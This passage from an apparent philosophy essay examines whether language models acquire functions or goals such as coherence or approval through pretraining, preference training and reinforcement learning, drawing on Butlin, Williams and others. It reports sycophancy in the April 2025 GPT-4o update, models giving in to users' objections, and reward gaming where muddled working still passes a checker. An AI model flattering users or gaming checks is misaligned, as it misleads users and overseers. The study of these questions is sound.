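As with the two-token network, the average slope for "nine" over these passages is its probability minus 0.6, here −0.5. A gradient descent step of size 1 raises the logit of "nine" by 0.5 and lowers that of "six" by the same amount, which moves the probability of the contradiction from 0.10 to 0.23. Further steps raise it to 0.60, where the average slope is zero. If some earlier training had given the network a habit of consistency, pretraining on these transcripts would remove it for speakers like this one.

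Pretraining mostly makes a network more coherent, because incoherent speakers are a small part of any training text. But the penalty falls when the network predicts what the writer wrote, whether or not the writer was coherent. So pretraining selects for probable text. There was selection of coherence only because probable text is usually coherent, just as there was selection of catching dark things because the frog's food was mostly dark.

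### Warsaw and Kraków

Williams reaches this verdict on pretraining by a different route. He asks whether a model that has only processed text can represent anything beyond text. Researchers have found that patterns inside language models mirror parts of the world. For example, the patterns that "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" produce differ from one another roughly as the colours do. But such matches arise easily, and this one could be a side effect, since the network may be mirroring how people use colour words, which in turn mirrors the colours. Williams counts a match as representation only if the network uses it and succeeds at its task because of it, so we need to know what that task is.

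His example is a question about the capital of Poland. Suppose the capital officially moves from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and most people go on writing "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it also goes on answering "Warsaw". That answer is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is as good as before if the task is to produce the likeliest next word. The weights and the output are the same under both descriptions, so we can't determine the task from them.

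Williams looks to the training history, as he did with the frog. He observes that pretraining does not select against a disposition to produce false, incoherent or inconsistent text when that text is the likeliest continuation of a passage. The muddled speaker is one such case.

Williams reaches a different verdict on models that have been through preference training. Their reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on raters' choices to score answers. Raters mark an answer down for being false, unhelpful or confused, and Williams concludes that this training selects against inappropriate answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness". A model trained this way can therefore have the task of answering appropriately, including truthfully, whereas a model with pretraining alone has the function of predicting the next token. Since Williams counts incoherence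 as one way of being inappropriate, his account gives the preference-trained model a standard of coherence that it can fail to meet.

Some researchers would ignore a model's training history. Williams mentions the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who is content to stipulate a task and measure how well the model does it. That is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a network is good at summarising reports, but it can't show that the network has an aim. Somebody else can stipulate a different task for the same network, and neither stipulation explains why the network has the weights it does.

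### What the raters pass on

One can use the Kraków example against Williams's conclusion by supposing that the rater hasn't heard about the move either. She then prefers "Warsaw" to "Kraków", and the reward model learns the same preference. Preference training stabilises a false answer because the rater believes it. The feedback reflects her opinion, which agrees with the facts only as far as she is well informed.

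*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a pretrained model's internal states represent statistics about which words tend to appear together, and that later training redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of outputs. The paper adds that a system may not need states directed at the world to have a competence such as understanding.

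Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) defend the more generous view, which is close to Williams's, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They hold that an internal state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and selection kept the state because carrying that information helped. They think language models can meet the first requirement because the people who wrote the training text lived in the world and wrote about it. For the second, they rely mainly on later training for factual accuracy, arguing that states that help a model give true answers persist through that training because of the information they carry. They make the same claim about pretraining only tentatively, and mostly for narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games.

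They would presumably reply to the Kraków problem that raters' beliefs are mostly true, and true for a reason. Someone who rewards "Warsaw" does so because she learned it through a chain of people that goes back to Poland. The chain is long, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains. This reply seems right about ordinary cases. The two standards still differ, though, because when raters' beliefs are false, training rewards answers that match the beliefs rather than the facts.

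In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023), the philosopher Florin Cojocariu takes this difference further. He accepts that training involves genuine selection and asks what standard it selects by. For the frog, the standard is survival. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world its detectors track also determines whether they last. For a language model, he argues, the standard is linguistic adequacy, and the model borrows its connection with the world from its raters. When a rater who knows about fire judges a piece of text, the model receives only a number that measures how good she found it.

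He illustrates the point with settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use words differently, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, because its states vary with its training text, which is about Earth. It will stop only when the settlers' writing enters that text.

These objections concern truth and apply less to coherence, because whether an answer contradicts itself depends mostly on the words on the page. Whether Warsaw is the capital depends on something in Poland, which neither the model nor perhaps the rater can inspect. But a rater who knows nothing about railways can see that a train cannot have left at both six and nine, and her low rating is a response to the contradiction itself. The model has the same words in its input, so it also has what it needs to detect the conflict. If the settlers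 have told the model that there is no air outside, its advice about fresh air conflicts with the conversation as well as with the facts about Mars, and it could avoid the mistake using the conversation alone. Some contradictions do depend on outside knowledge, such as the one between a drug recommendation and a patient's enzyme deficiency, and the objections still apply to those.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises a more general doubt about whether language models could have "world-involving" functions at all. A theorist who says that a model talks about the world has to claim that it has functions directed at particular things in the world, which is a much stronger claim than that it has the function of being coherent. Cojocariu's phrase for what training selects, "linguistic adequacy", would on most readings include coherence.

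So his argument leaves open whether preference training selects for coherence. It also raises the question of whose standard this is, since the same procedure would have produced dreamlike answers full of contradictions if the raters had preferred them. But a standard that comes from the raters can still shape the model. In the same way, a pigeon breeder's taste decides which birds breed, and fantails have fanned tails because of how those tails look.

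### Tracking coherence in order to predict

A defender of the selection account can also argue that a part can have its own function because it helps the whole perform a different one. A heart valve has the function of stopping blood from flowing backwards because this helps the heart to pump. Similarly, part of a network could have the function of tracking coherence because this helps the network to predict text. The fact that pretraining selects for probable text overall would then be no objection to the account.

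We can use the muddled speaker to estimate how large the benefit could be. Suppose that nine in ten transcripts come from careful speakers, who contradict themselves about the time of the train 1 per cent of the time, and one in ten comes from somebody like the man above, who does so 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that six and nine are the only answers and are equally common. A network that stores no record of the time first mentioned can only give each answer a probability of 50 per cent, for a penalty of 0.69. A network that stores the time but can't distinguish careful speakers from muddled ones does best by giving the contradiction a probability of 6.9 per cent everywhere, for an average penalty of 0.25. A network that also distinguishes the speakers can give the contradiction the right probability for each kind, which lowers the penalty to 0.12. Most of the improvement comes from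 keeping track of what would be consistent. Gradient descent can readily build a part that does this, and keep the part because it does.

Such a part would only have the function of registering which continuation fits the earlier text, though. The network uses this information to continue a careful speaker's text coherently, and to contradict a muddled speaker's earlier statements at the right rate. When the network writes "nine", both the tracking part and the network have worked properly. Pretraining can therefore give a part the function of *tracking* coherence without giving the network the function of *producing* it.

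Williams allows for this possibility in his discussion of capitals. A model might first work out the real capital and then move away from it if the text so far suggests a writer who knows little geography. He stresses that it might equally skip the first step and rely directly on which country and city names appear together in text. Both methods give Paris for France, but they can give different answers for Australia, where Sydney may be the city writers mention most often.

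The same doubt applies to the train example. In ordinary transcripts, a network could do well by repeating the time it has seen. Repetition and consistency go together there, like darkness and food, and to separate them we need a sentence such as "The train was due out at six but was three hours late, so it left at", where repetition gives "six" and consistency gives "nine". Real text contains many such sentences, and a network that only repeated words would predict them badly. This is a reason to expect pretraining to favour a part that tracks whether text makes sense, but it doesn't show that any given network has one. The network might have a large collection of simpler tricks instead.

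To find out, Williams suggests altering the network's internal states to match the real relations more closely, and separately to match the word statistics more closely, then seeing which change improves performance on the network's own task more. He criticises a study by Chen and colleagues for measuring performance on a different task. They pushed the internal states of two pretrained models away from the correct map coordinates of cities, and the models became much worse at naming the country a city is in. But the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, while pretraining had scored them by whether they were probable. For coherence, the corresponding test would disturb the part suspected of tracking consistency and measure how well the network then predicts both careful and muddled speakers. If the part is for tracking consistency, both predictions should get worse.

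*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) makes an argument that resembles the one from nesting but has a different basis. It points out that a model built to discuss baseball and one built to give baking advice both predict the next token, so this description can't explain why only one of them knows how to whisk an egg. The paper comes closest to nesting when it remarks that a model has learned networks of associations among tokens, which make its good predictions and sensible sentences possible. This shows that the associations serve prediction, but the paper doesn't address whether any of them has the function of keeping a text consistent.

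Grzankowski and colleagues' main argument is that a thing's function can change when it is modified to suit a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was developed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people now use it as a lubricant, but its makers have hardly changed the formula to suit that use, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still a water displacer, however well it lubricates. By this test, a pretrained model doesn't gain the function of producing coherent answers just because users like them. It would gain that function through further training that adjusts it for that purpose, and they think training on human ratings does this.

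They compare learning with natural selection by imagining a model that tries a response and becomes more likely to repeat it if it succeeds. This describes preference training better than pretraining, where the model doesn't try out responses. They say raters might be training a model, for example, to answer questions to the user's satisfaction or to be agreeable in tone, and neither is the same as being coherent.

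### Coherence or approval?

In preference training, the feedback is on the model's own answers, and a rater who notices a contradiction will usually prefer an answer without it. Coherence therefore helps cause approval, and approval changes the weights. Similarly, a frog gets fed by catching flies, and we say its tongue is for catching flies. By that reasoning, some of the weights are for producing coherent answers, because coherent answers won approval.

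The chain fails wherever raters value something else more than coherence, or don't notice a contradiction. Suppose raters repeatedly compare a blunt, consistent answer with a warm one that contradicts itself in its fourth paragraph. In 30 per cent of the comparisons the rater spots the contradiction and chooses the blunt answer, and in the other 70 per cent she misses it and chooses the warm one. A common kind of reward model gives each answer a score *r* and predicts that a rater will prefer the warm answer with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*_blunt − *r*_warm)). To match the raters, it has to score the warm answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training on these scores makes the self-contradicting answer more likely, even though, as with the muddled speaker, the procedure works exactly as its formula requires.

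OpenAI ran into a conflict between approval and quality in April 2025. On the 25th it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In an explanation published on 2 May, OpenAI traced the fault to several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Its standard evaluations had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

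The episode supports the view that preference training selects for approval. As far as OpenAI could tell, the model became more agreeable after the reward gave more weight to what users liked, and the users who tested it did like it. On this reading, the model gave the kind of answer the new signal favoured, and it failed only by the standard of its designers, who wanted something better than pleasing answers. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would be, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its explanation was a belief about their combined effect.

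The episode is less useful as a test of coherence, because flattery can be coherent. A model may praise a foolish business plan in well-ordered, consistent paragraphs. The episode instead shows approval diverging from honesty and good judgement. Users notice a muddled answer more readily than undeserved praise, so training for approval probably preserves coherence better than candour.

Training for approval threatens consistency over time. Suppose a user tells the model on Monday that he ought to quit his job, and on Tuesday that quitting would be madness. If the model warmly agrees both times, he may approve of both replies, since each is coherent on its own and he rates them separately, even though they contradict each other. The same pressure may explain ChatGPT's habit of apologising to students and switching to a new answer, since people who object to an answer are often happier when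 the model concedes. If raters judge replies one at a time, training can select for coherence within a reply while doing little for coherence between replies.

Raters could instead judge whole conversations. Training would then reward or penalise an early reply for its effect on what came after it. If the model agreed with one claim on Monday and a contradictory one on Tuesday, Monday's agreement would count against it. This would change how much training favours coherence, and it would also meet a condition that Butlin considers necessary for a system to have goals, which is that learning favours its outputs for what they lead to later in an episode.

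## What kind of training gives a system a goal and not only a function?

A thing can succeed or fail at a function or at a goal, and Butlin uses the heart to show the difference. The heart's function sets a standard for each beat, so a heart that stops pumping has failed. But nobody explains a heartbeat as a step toward something the heart is pursuing. A rat searching a maze for cheese has a goal, which sets a standard for the whole search, so a left turn that brings no cheese is still a good move if the cheese lies three corners further on. A glacier has neither, since there is no wrong way for it to carve a valley. Butlin calls a system with goals an agent, and he argues that only some kinds of learning produce agents.

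If he is right, part of a language model could have the function of tracking contradictions, and perform that function well, even if the model as a whole had no goal. Whether the model had a goal would depend on how its developers trained it.

### Dretske's conditions and the red pellets

Butlin starts from the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird pecks at whatever it finds. Its visual system goes into a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird comes to peck whenever it is in that state. On Dretske's theory the pecking is an action because it meets three conditions:

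1. A type of internal state correlates with a feature of the environment. The bird's visual state correlates with red pellets.
2. The system learns to produce a type of output when it is in that state. The bird learns to peck.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature. If the visual state had come and gone at random, pecking during it would rarely have paid, and the bird would not have formed the habit.

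The third condition connects the behaviour to thought. The bird has come to use the state as a sign of pellets, so Dretske counts the state as a belief, in a modest sense, that there are red pellets ahead. The belief's content then helps to explain why the bird pecks.

The conditions require learning in order to exclude things that merely respond. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but it did not learn to do this. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, did not learn its response either. Its flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must register the season.

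The image classifier AlexNet did learn. The pattern of activity that panda pictures produce in it came to lead to the answer "panda" because that pattern is correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, although it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, and Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak. Dretske could have replied that AlexNet performs very simple actions, and that reply would be hard to dismiss if the objection rested only on our reluctance to call a classifier an agent. But Butlin also finds that AlexNet's training differs from that of systems that do seem to pursue something.

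### How a late reward reaches an early move

His comparison is with DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. It received the screen's pixels and the score, and its outputs were joystick moves. AlexNet's training supplied the correct label for every picture, and its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. By contrast, nobody told DQN the correct move, and every move affected the next screen. A move that leaves the score unchanged can also be the only way to reach a part of the game where the points are, so DQN needed a way to credit early moves for later points.

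The method is called Q-learning. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action there. After each move it calculates the temporal-difference error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward from the move just made, *s′* is the new situation, and *a′* is the action with the highest estimate in *s′*. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The error is the difference between the program's estimate before the move and the estimate it can make one move later. The program then adjusts *Q*(*s*, *a*) to remove part of this error.

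In a simple game, a player can earn 10 points in three moves by taking a key, walking to a locked door, and opening it to reach treasure. Nothing else on the route earns points. At the start, the player can instead pick up a coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the game. In this example, γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and the program shifts each estimate by half of the error. The table gives the estimates after each game in which the program happens to reach the treasure.

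| Successful games | Take the key | Walk to the door | Open the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first game, taking the key and walking to the door bring no reward and lead to situations where every estimate is 0, so their errors are 0. Opening the door brings 10 points and ends the game, so its error is 10 and its estimate rises to 5. In the second game, the error for walking to the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25 although walking earns no reward. In the third, the error for taking the key is 0.9 × 2.25, or about 2.03, which raises its estimate to 1.01. We can suppose the program has learned from other games that the coin is worth 1 point, so from then on it prefers the key.

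Without the middle term of the formula, the error would be *R* − *Q*(*s*, *a*), the estimate for the key would stay at 0 no matter how often the program found the treasure, and the program would always take the coin.

### Butlin's instrumental view

Butlin builds his account of agency on this sensitivity to consequences. On his instrumental view, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. Second, that process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it is influenced by information about which outputs lead to which later inputs, and that it functions to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction. AlexNet meets only the first condition, while the game player meets both.

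Supervised learning, in which every input comes with its correct output, has no equivalent of the middle term. When AlexNet classifies a picture of a panda as a bear, gradient descent compares the output with the picture's label, and no *s′* depends on that output. Butlin adds that the method would be the same even if one did. If a website showed more pandas every time AlexNet output "panda", training would still correct each output using the picture's label, regardless of what the output had led to.

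Q-learning is only one way to meet the second condition. The program R-Max learns which situation follows each action, then looks several moves ahead before choosing. At the other extreme, Monte Carlo control plays many games to the end under a fixed policy and records how much reward followed each move. If a program took the key in 20 games and reached the treasure in 12 of them, taking the key averages 6 points, which is more than the coin gives. This program never represents what the key leads to, but it still learns to take the key because of what the key leads to, and for Butlin that meets the second condition.

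He excludes two methods related to reinforcement learning. A program that plans a route with a map supplied by its programmer chooses its steps for what they lead to, but it hasn't learned anything. In a bandit problem, a program learns which of several slot machines pays best, but pulling one lever doesn't change the situation it faces on the next pull.

Engineers often freeze a system after training, so it learns nothing more. Butlin says such a system remains an agent, because its history of learning still explains what it does. This matters for chatbots, whose weights stay fixed while people talk to them. He also says a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of its outputs.

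### The mimic

Somebody could record the finished game player and use the recordings to train a second network by supervised learning. In the first room the recorded player always takes the key, so gradient descent raises the probability of "take the key" in that room, just as it raised the probability of "Oker" in the two-token network. The second network ends up playing as well as the first player, but Butlin denies that it has a goal.

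We can see his reason by changing the game. Suppose that somebody empties the room behind the door before the mimic's training starts, but leaves the recordings alone. The mimic receives the same corrections it would have received otherwise, so it still learns to take the key, even though the key no longer leads to treasure. A reinforcement learner trained in the altered game would have learned to take the coin. The treasure at the end of the route affected how the first player learned, but it affected how the mimic learned only by shaping the recordings.

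Butlin requires that an agent's learning respond to how useful its behaviour is. The mimic learned useful moves, but its learning did not respond to their usefulness. Nobody could tell the two players apart by watching them play, so on his view, whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned its behaviour.

Developers' example conversations, in which an assistant answers well, train a model the way the recordings train the mimic. If an example contains a graceful correction of an earlier mistake, the model learns to produce one at that point. The weights change in the same way whether or not the correction helped the conversation.

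### Models that only predict text

In 2022 Butlin applied his view to the large language models of the day, such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and concluded that models trained only to predict text are not agents. If a model in pretraining predicts "Oder" and the text continues with "Oker", the next input contains "Oker". The model's predictions never become part of its later inputs, so it cannot learn to exploit their effects. He thinks the way people use these models obscures this, because when a model writes a paragraph, each word does become part of the next input. Some foresight would then be useful, but pretraining gave the model no opportunity to acquire any. Butlin argues that to write one word for the sake of later ones, a system needs training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and a way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs.

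Pretraining shapes some calculations for the sake of later forecasts, because the network reuses parts of its work on earlier tokens when it forecasts later ones. But the training text has already fixed the tokens, so pretraining cannot favour writing one word over another because of what comes after it. Butlin adds that a model might learn to look ahead at likely continuations before it forecasts a word. If it did so only to forecast that word better, it still would not be an agent.

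He has since softened this verdict. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides summarising a later paper of his, reports that he now treats chatbots without further training as a borderline case. The doubt comes from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. If a model does this systematically enough, it may be adjusting its outputs in response to their results within a single conversation. *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the slides of a talk by Butlin, gives the extreme case of algorithm distillation, in which a network with the same basic design as a language model can link rewards in its input with its earlier actions and change what it does next. Training only to predict the next word could in principle lead to something similar, though whether it has would need to be checked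 for each model.

### Scoring whole answers

Preference training by reinforcement learning has both features Butlin found missing in 2022. The model writes its own answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward model's score for the finished answer determines how the weights change.

Suppose users ask a model whether a group can fit into the available cars, and it starts half of its answers with "Yes" and the other half with "Let's count". The arithmetic contradicts the opening in half of the "Yes" answers, while only one in ten of the "Let's count" answers contains a contradiction. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it has no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 0.5 after "Yes", 0.9 after "Let's count", and 0.7 overall.

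A common kind of reinforcement learning makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's reward was above average, and less likely if it was below. With a step size of 1, the average update to the first token raises the logit of "Let's" by 0.1 and lowers that of "Yes" by 0.1, which moves the probability of "Let's" from 0.50 to 0.55. "Let's count" becomes more likely because of the sentences it leads to, just as the key gained value from the treasure, even though it is no more coherent than "Yes" when the model writes it. Pretraining would only match how often writers began such answers with "Yes", whatever they wrote next.

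This training closely resembles Monte Carlo control if each token counts as an output. That description fits how a chatbot usually works, since it commits to each token as it goes and has to continue from whatever it has written. The training could also be described as a bandit problem, in which the user's question is the situation, the whole answer is a single action, and the reward arrives at once. Butlin himself treats whole sentences as the outputs of some translation programs, but those programs compare several complete sentences before they commit to one. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that Butlin also concludes that models trained this way are agents at the level of tokens, though the training goes prompt by prompt and not conversation by conversation.

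The only environment the model acts on here is its own text. That is the relevant environment for coherence within an answer, which depends on how later words fit earlier ones. It would be a weak basis for a goal such as changing a user's mind, since the training doesn't involve the user's replies. A goal of staying consistent from one reply to the next would still need raters who score whole conversations.

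Some evidence also suggests that this training changes what models do, not just how politely they do it. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared models before and after preference training by reinforcement learning and found that the later versions were consistently worse at predicting text, even text similar to their preference data. The gap remained after further training on the prediction task. The paper infers that such models are doing something other than capturing the statistics of text. This is only weak evidence that they have acquired a goal, because almost any change to weights that pretraining had tuned for prediction would make the predictions worse.

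### Preferences without any attempts

Some preference training involves no reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In direct preference optimisation, which became popular in 2023, developers start with a fixed set of answer pairs in which raters have marked the better answer. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The model writes no answers of its own during training, and there is no reward model.

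The method fails Butlin's 2022 criterion as worded, since the model's outputs never affect its inputs during training. But it comes closer to passing than the mimic's training does. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so when raters prefer an answer, training makes its opening words more likely along with the ending they preferred. If the raters had chosen the other answer, training would have made those words less likely. The mimic's training, by contrast, was the same whether or not there was any treasure.

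The fixed pairs don't show how well this model does after a given opening. Suppose a more capable model wrote the winning answers, and it usually began with "Yes" and then got the arithmetic right. Training on these pairs will raise the probability of "Yes" in a weaker model that goes on to contradict itself, because the training rewards the opening for how the stronger model's answers turned out. Reinforcement learning on the weaker model's own answers would lower that probability, as in the example of the cars.

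Much depends on where the pairs of answers come from. If developers have the model write both answers, train it on the raters' choices, and repeat with new answers, the procedure is nearly the same as Monte Carlo control, which also tries a fixed policy many times before improving it. Training of this kind should meet Butlin's criterion, whatever the developers call it. If the pairs come from another source and there is only one round of training, I would put it nearer to the mimic, because none of the model's own episodes has affected its weights.

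### Tasks with many steps

By 2025 and 2026, developers were also using reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks with checkable results. In mathematics, the model writes pages of working before it gives an answer. In programming, it reads files, edits them, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again, and it gets the reward only if the finished program passes. Butlin's second condition fits this training best. The error messages are inputs caused by the model's own edits, in an environment that responds by its own rules, so the objection about bandits no longer applies.

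*instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the difference between a function and a goal as a matter of degree. A predictor that is graded as soon as it gives its output takes no intermediate steps in the world. A game player that needs thousands of moves to earn any reward must learn a policy made up almost entirely of intermediate steps. On this scale, preference training on single answers is in the middle, and a programming task that takes hours is well toward the game player's end.

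Coherence helps a model on tasks where training rewards correct answers. Suppose a model uses *x* for the number of adults at a concert and, twenty lines later, for the number of children. It will usually get the wrong answer and no reward. Attempts that keep the symbols consistent are rewarded more often, so training makes the model more likely to do this, and perhaps to go back and check. When the model then writes "wait" in the middle of its working, it can be because earlier checks led to rewards, and no longer only because people write "wait" at such points.

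Not every correction a model makes need have this explanation. Butlin counts an output as an action only if the right kind of learning helped to produce it, and he notes that not all of an agent's outputs are actions. Pretraining may have produced the habit of writing "however" after a contradiction, and later training may have left it unchanged. If so, the model could have goals, but its retraction about the river in Braunschweig would not be part of pursuing them. Some internal states of language models seem to evaluate things as good or bad, and Butlin similarly suggests in his talk that they arise more from modelling characters in text than from reinforcement learning.

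### A goal of being coherent, or of being rewarded?

In the game, the player took the key only to reach the treasure, which was what the reward measured. If the treasure had been in the first room, the same training would not have taught the player to take the key. On Butlin's account, the player has a goal because its moves contribute to greater reward over the episode, so the most direct description of its goal is a high score.

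By that reasoning, long tasks with a checker give a model the goal of passing the check, and coherent working is one means to it. If the model confuses adults with children twice and the two mistakes cancel out, it has still met that goal. It earns the full reward, and training makes the muddled working more likely.

Pretraining and supervised training on example conversations give a model neither a goal of coherence nor a goal of approval. Preference training on whole answers comes closer to giving it a goal of coherence, because contradictions usually lower approval. But the reward measures approval, so this training can give a model at most the goal of approval within an answer, with coherence as a means that usually works. A goal of coherence in its own right would need a reward that depended on coherence over an episode, such as one from a checker that read a whole conversation and gave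 no points for any contradiction the model had left unresolved. Even then, training would favour whatever the checker counted as coherence. If the checker were reliable, actual coherence would explain the rewards, as food value explains the frog's snapping, and it would be fair to say the model had a goal of being coherent.

Saying that a model has the goal of being rewarded means that it produces some outputs because similar outputs brought rewards. The model need not think about reward or be able to recognise it. In the talk, Butlin points out that in the simplest arrangement the reward changes the weights only after the network has processed its input, so it doesn't affect that processing. Researchers in reinforcement learning often treat every goal as the maximisation of some reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this among the field's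 dogmas. Someone who rejects it could still accept Butlin's account of which systems have goals, but deny that reward is always the best description of those goals. For example, the goal of reaching the treasure explains the game player's moves just as well as the goal of getting a high score, and the two goals would diverge only if somebody changed the scoring.

### Is the condition too easy or too hard to meet?

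The instrumental view seems too generous, because it counts the program with the key and the door as an agent with a goal, even though that program needs only a handful of numbers in a table. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a stricter test, on which an agent must be able to model what would happen if it took different actions. The table program would fail, because it stores that taking the key is worth 8.1 but not that the key opens a door. R-Max would come closer to passing, since it stores what each action leads to.

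Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply a different standard in *Transforming Agency*. They call ChatGPT "a library-that-talks" and deny that it has autonomous agency, partly because it lacks a living body that senses and moves. They grant that it can take part in tasks with a purposeful structure, but hold that the purposes are not its own. On this view the method of training would matter little, because no method gives a network a body. The view may be right about autonomy, but it puts AlexNet and DQN in the same class, so it can't explain the difference Butlin noticed between them.

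*Validity Is What You Need* (2025) notes that chatbot services collect users' approval through "like" buttons and train their models to get more of it, much as social media companies tune their feeds. Under a definition of agency drawn from reinforcement learning, these chatbots are already agents, which the paper takes as a sign that the criteria are less precise than they look.

Butlin would reply that he is describing the least that agency requires. He says his account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind while acting, or for an animal to act from a goal rather than a habit. The table program has a goal on his account, but it can still behave as if from habit. If somebody empties the room behind the door, the program will go on fetching the key for several games until its estimates fall, much as a person might reach for a light switch where it used to be. A model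 with this sort of goal might reliably produce coherent text and have nothing in mind.

Such a goal would not be a desire either. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes an example that Butlin takes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, about a man who turns on every radio he finds. He sees nothing good in doing so, and the disposition is unconnected to anything else he cares about. He has something like a goal, yet we hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. According to the slides, Butlin thinks that desires must also figure in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make a creature's desires fit together.

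The opposite complaint is that the condition leaves out too much. Dennett asked Dretske why behaviour must come from learning rather than from evolution or design. A digger wasp prepares a burrow, stocks it with prey and lays an egg there, in a largely inherited sequence. It seems perverse to deny that its digging has a goal merely because the wasp didn't learn it. Butlin answers that without a learning requirement, thermostats and plants would count as agents, and he suggests that agents need some independence from the information that their designers or evolution built into them. But he accepts Dretske's requirement without fully defending it.

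Butlin's second condition would exclude a thermostat even if learning were optional, because the thermostat's response doesn't serve any later step. The wasp's digging does serve a later step, and natural selection favoured it for that reason. Selection depends on how many offspring a whole life produces, and it affects every inherited disposition that contributed, roughly as Monte Carlo control credits the result of a finished game to the moves that led to it. Butlin writes at one point of a history of "learning or selection of a particular kind", although the instrumental view mentions only learning. A version that allowed either would include the wasp and exclude the thermostat.

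Designed systems are harder to accommodate. Suppose an engineer wrote a chess program by hand, with no learning in it. A goal of winning would still seem to explain its sacrifices, but on Butlin's view it has no goal, because a planner that has learned nothing has too little autonomy. Even if the purpose was originally the engineer's, it can still be useful to say that the program is trying to win. The instrumental view is therefore more convincing as a sufficient condition for a minimal goal than as a necessary one. For language models, this means that reinforcement learning on their own outputs is good evidence of a goal, but its absence doesn't prove that a model has none. Anyone who attributes a goal to a model with only pretraining has to find another source for that goal, and the obvious candidates are the people whose writing the model learned to predict.

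## Does imitating coherent people pass on their aim or only its outward signs?

People who write coherently usually mean to. If a model with only pretraining has an aim at coherence, it presumably got the aim from them, by learning to write what they write. According to the imitation objection, all it got was the look of their writing. In steps, the objection is this:

1. People who write coherent text mostly do so because they aim at coherence.
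2. Pretraining adjusted the model to match text by these people.
3. Training a system to match what an aim produces gives the system the outward signs of the aim but not the aim.
4. So the model would write coherently even without an aim at coherence.
5. If a system would show a feature with or without an aim, the feature is no evidence of the aim.
6. So the coherence of the model's text is evidence of the writers' aim and not of the model's own.

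Premise 1 is roughly true. Premise 2 fairly describes pretraining, where the penalty depends only on what the writer wrote next, but it leaves out reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Premise 5 is an ordinary rule of evidence. If systems with and without the aim are equally likely to write coherently, coherent text shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which kind of system wrote it.

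*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares recent work on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Such anecdotes persuaded many people that apes could master language, and hardly anyone asked what else might produce the signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace then reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was sixteen signs repeatedly asking for an orange. Terrace suggested that the chimpanzees had learned that signing a lot brought treats sooner. If so, Nim did have an aim, but it was to get the orange rather than to form a sentence.

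When a model writes "however" to repair a contradiction, the mundane explanation is that people write "however" at such points. Summerfield and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise even elaborate human schemes from their training text. Repairing a contradiction is much simpler than scheming, so models could plausibly learn it the same way.

Premise 3 is the weak one, and it can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that matching *can* produce the signs of an aim without the aim. This is plainly true, as any recorded voice shows, and it is enough to support the conclusion that coherent text alone doesn't prove a model aims at coherence. The ambitious reading is that matching *never* passes on the aim. If that is true, a model with only pretraining has no aim at coherence, but whether it is true depends on what sort of copying pretraining is.

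### A fly, an actor and an apprentice

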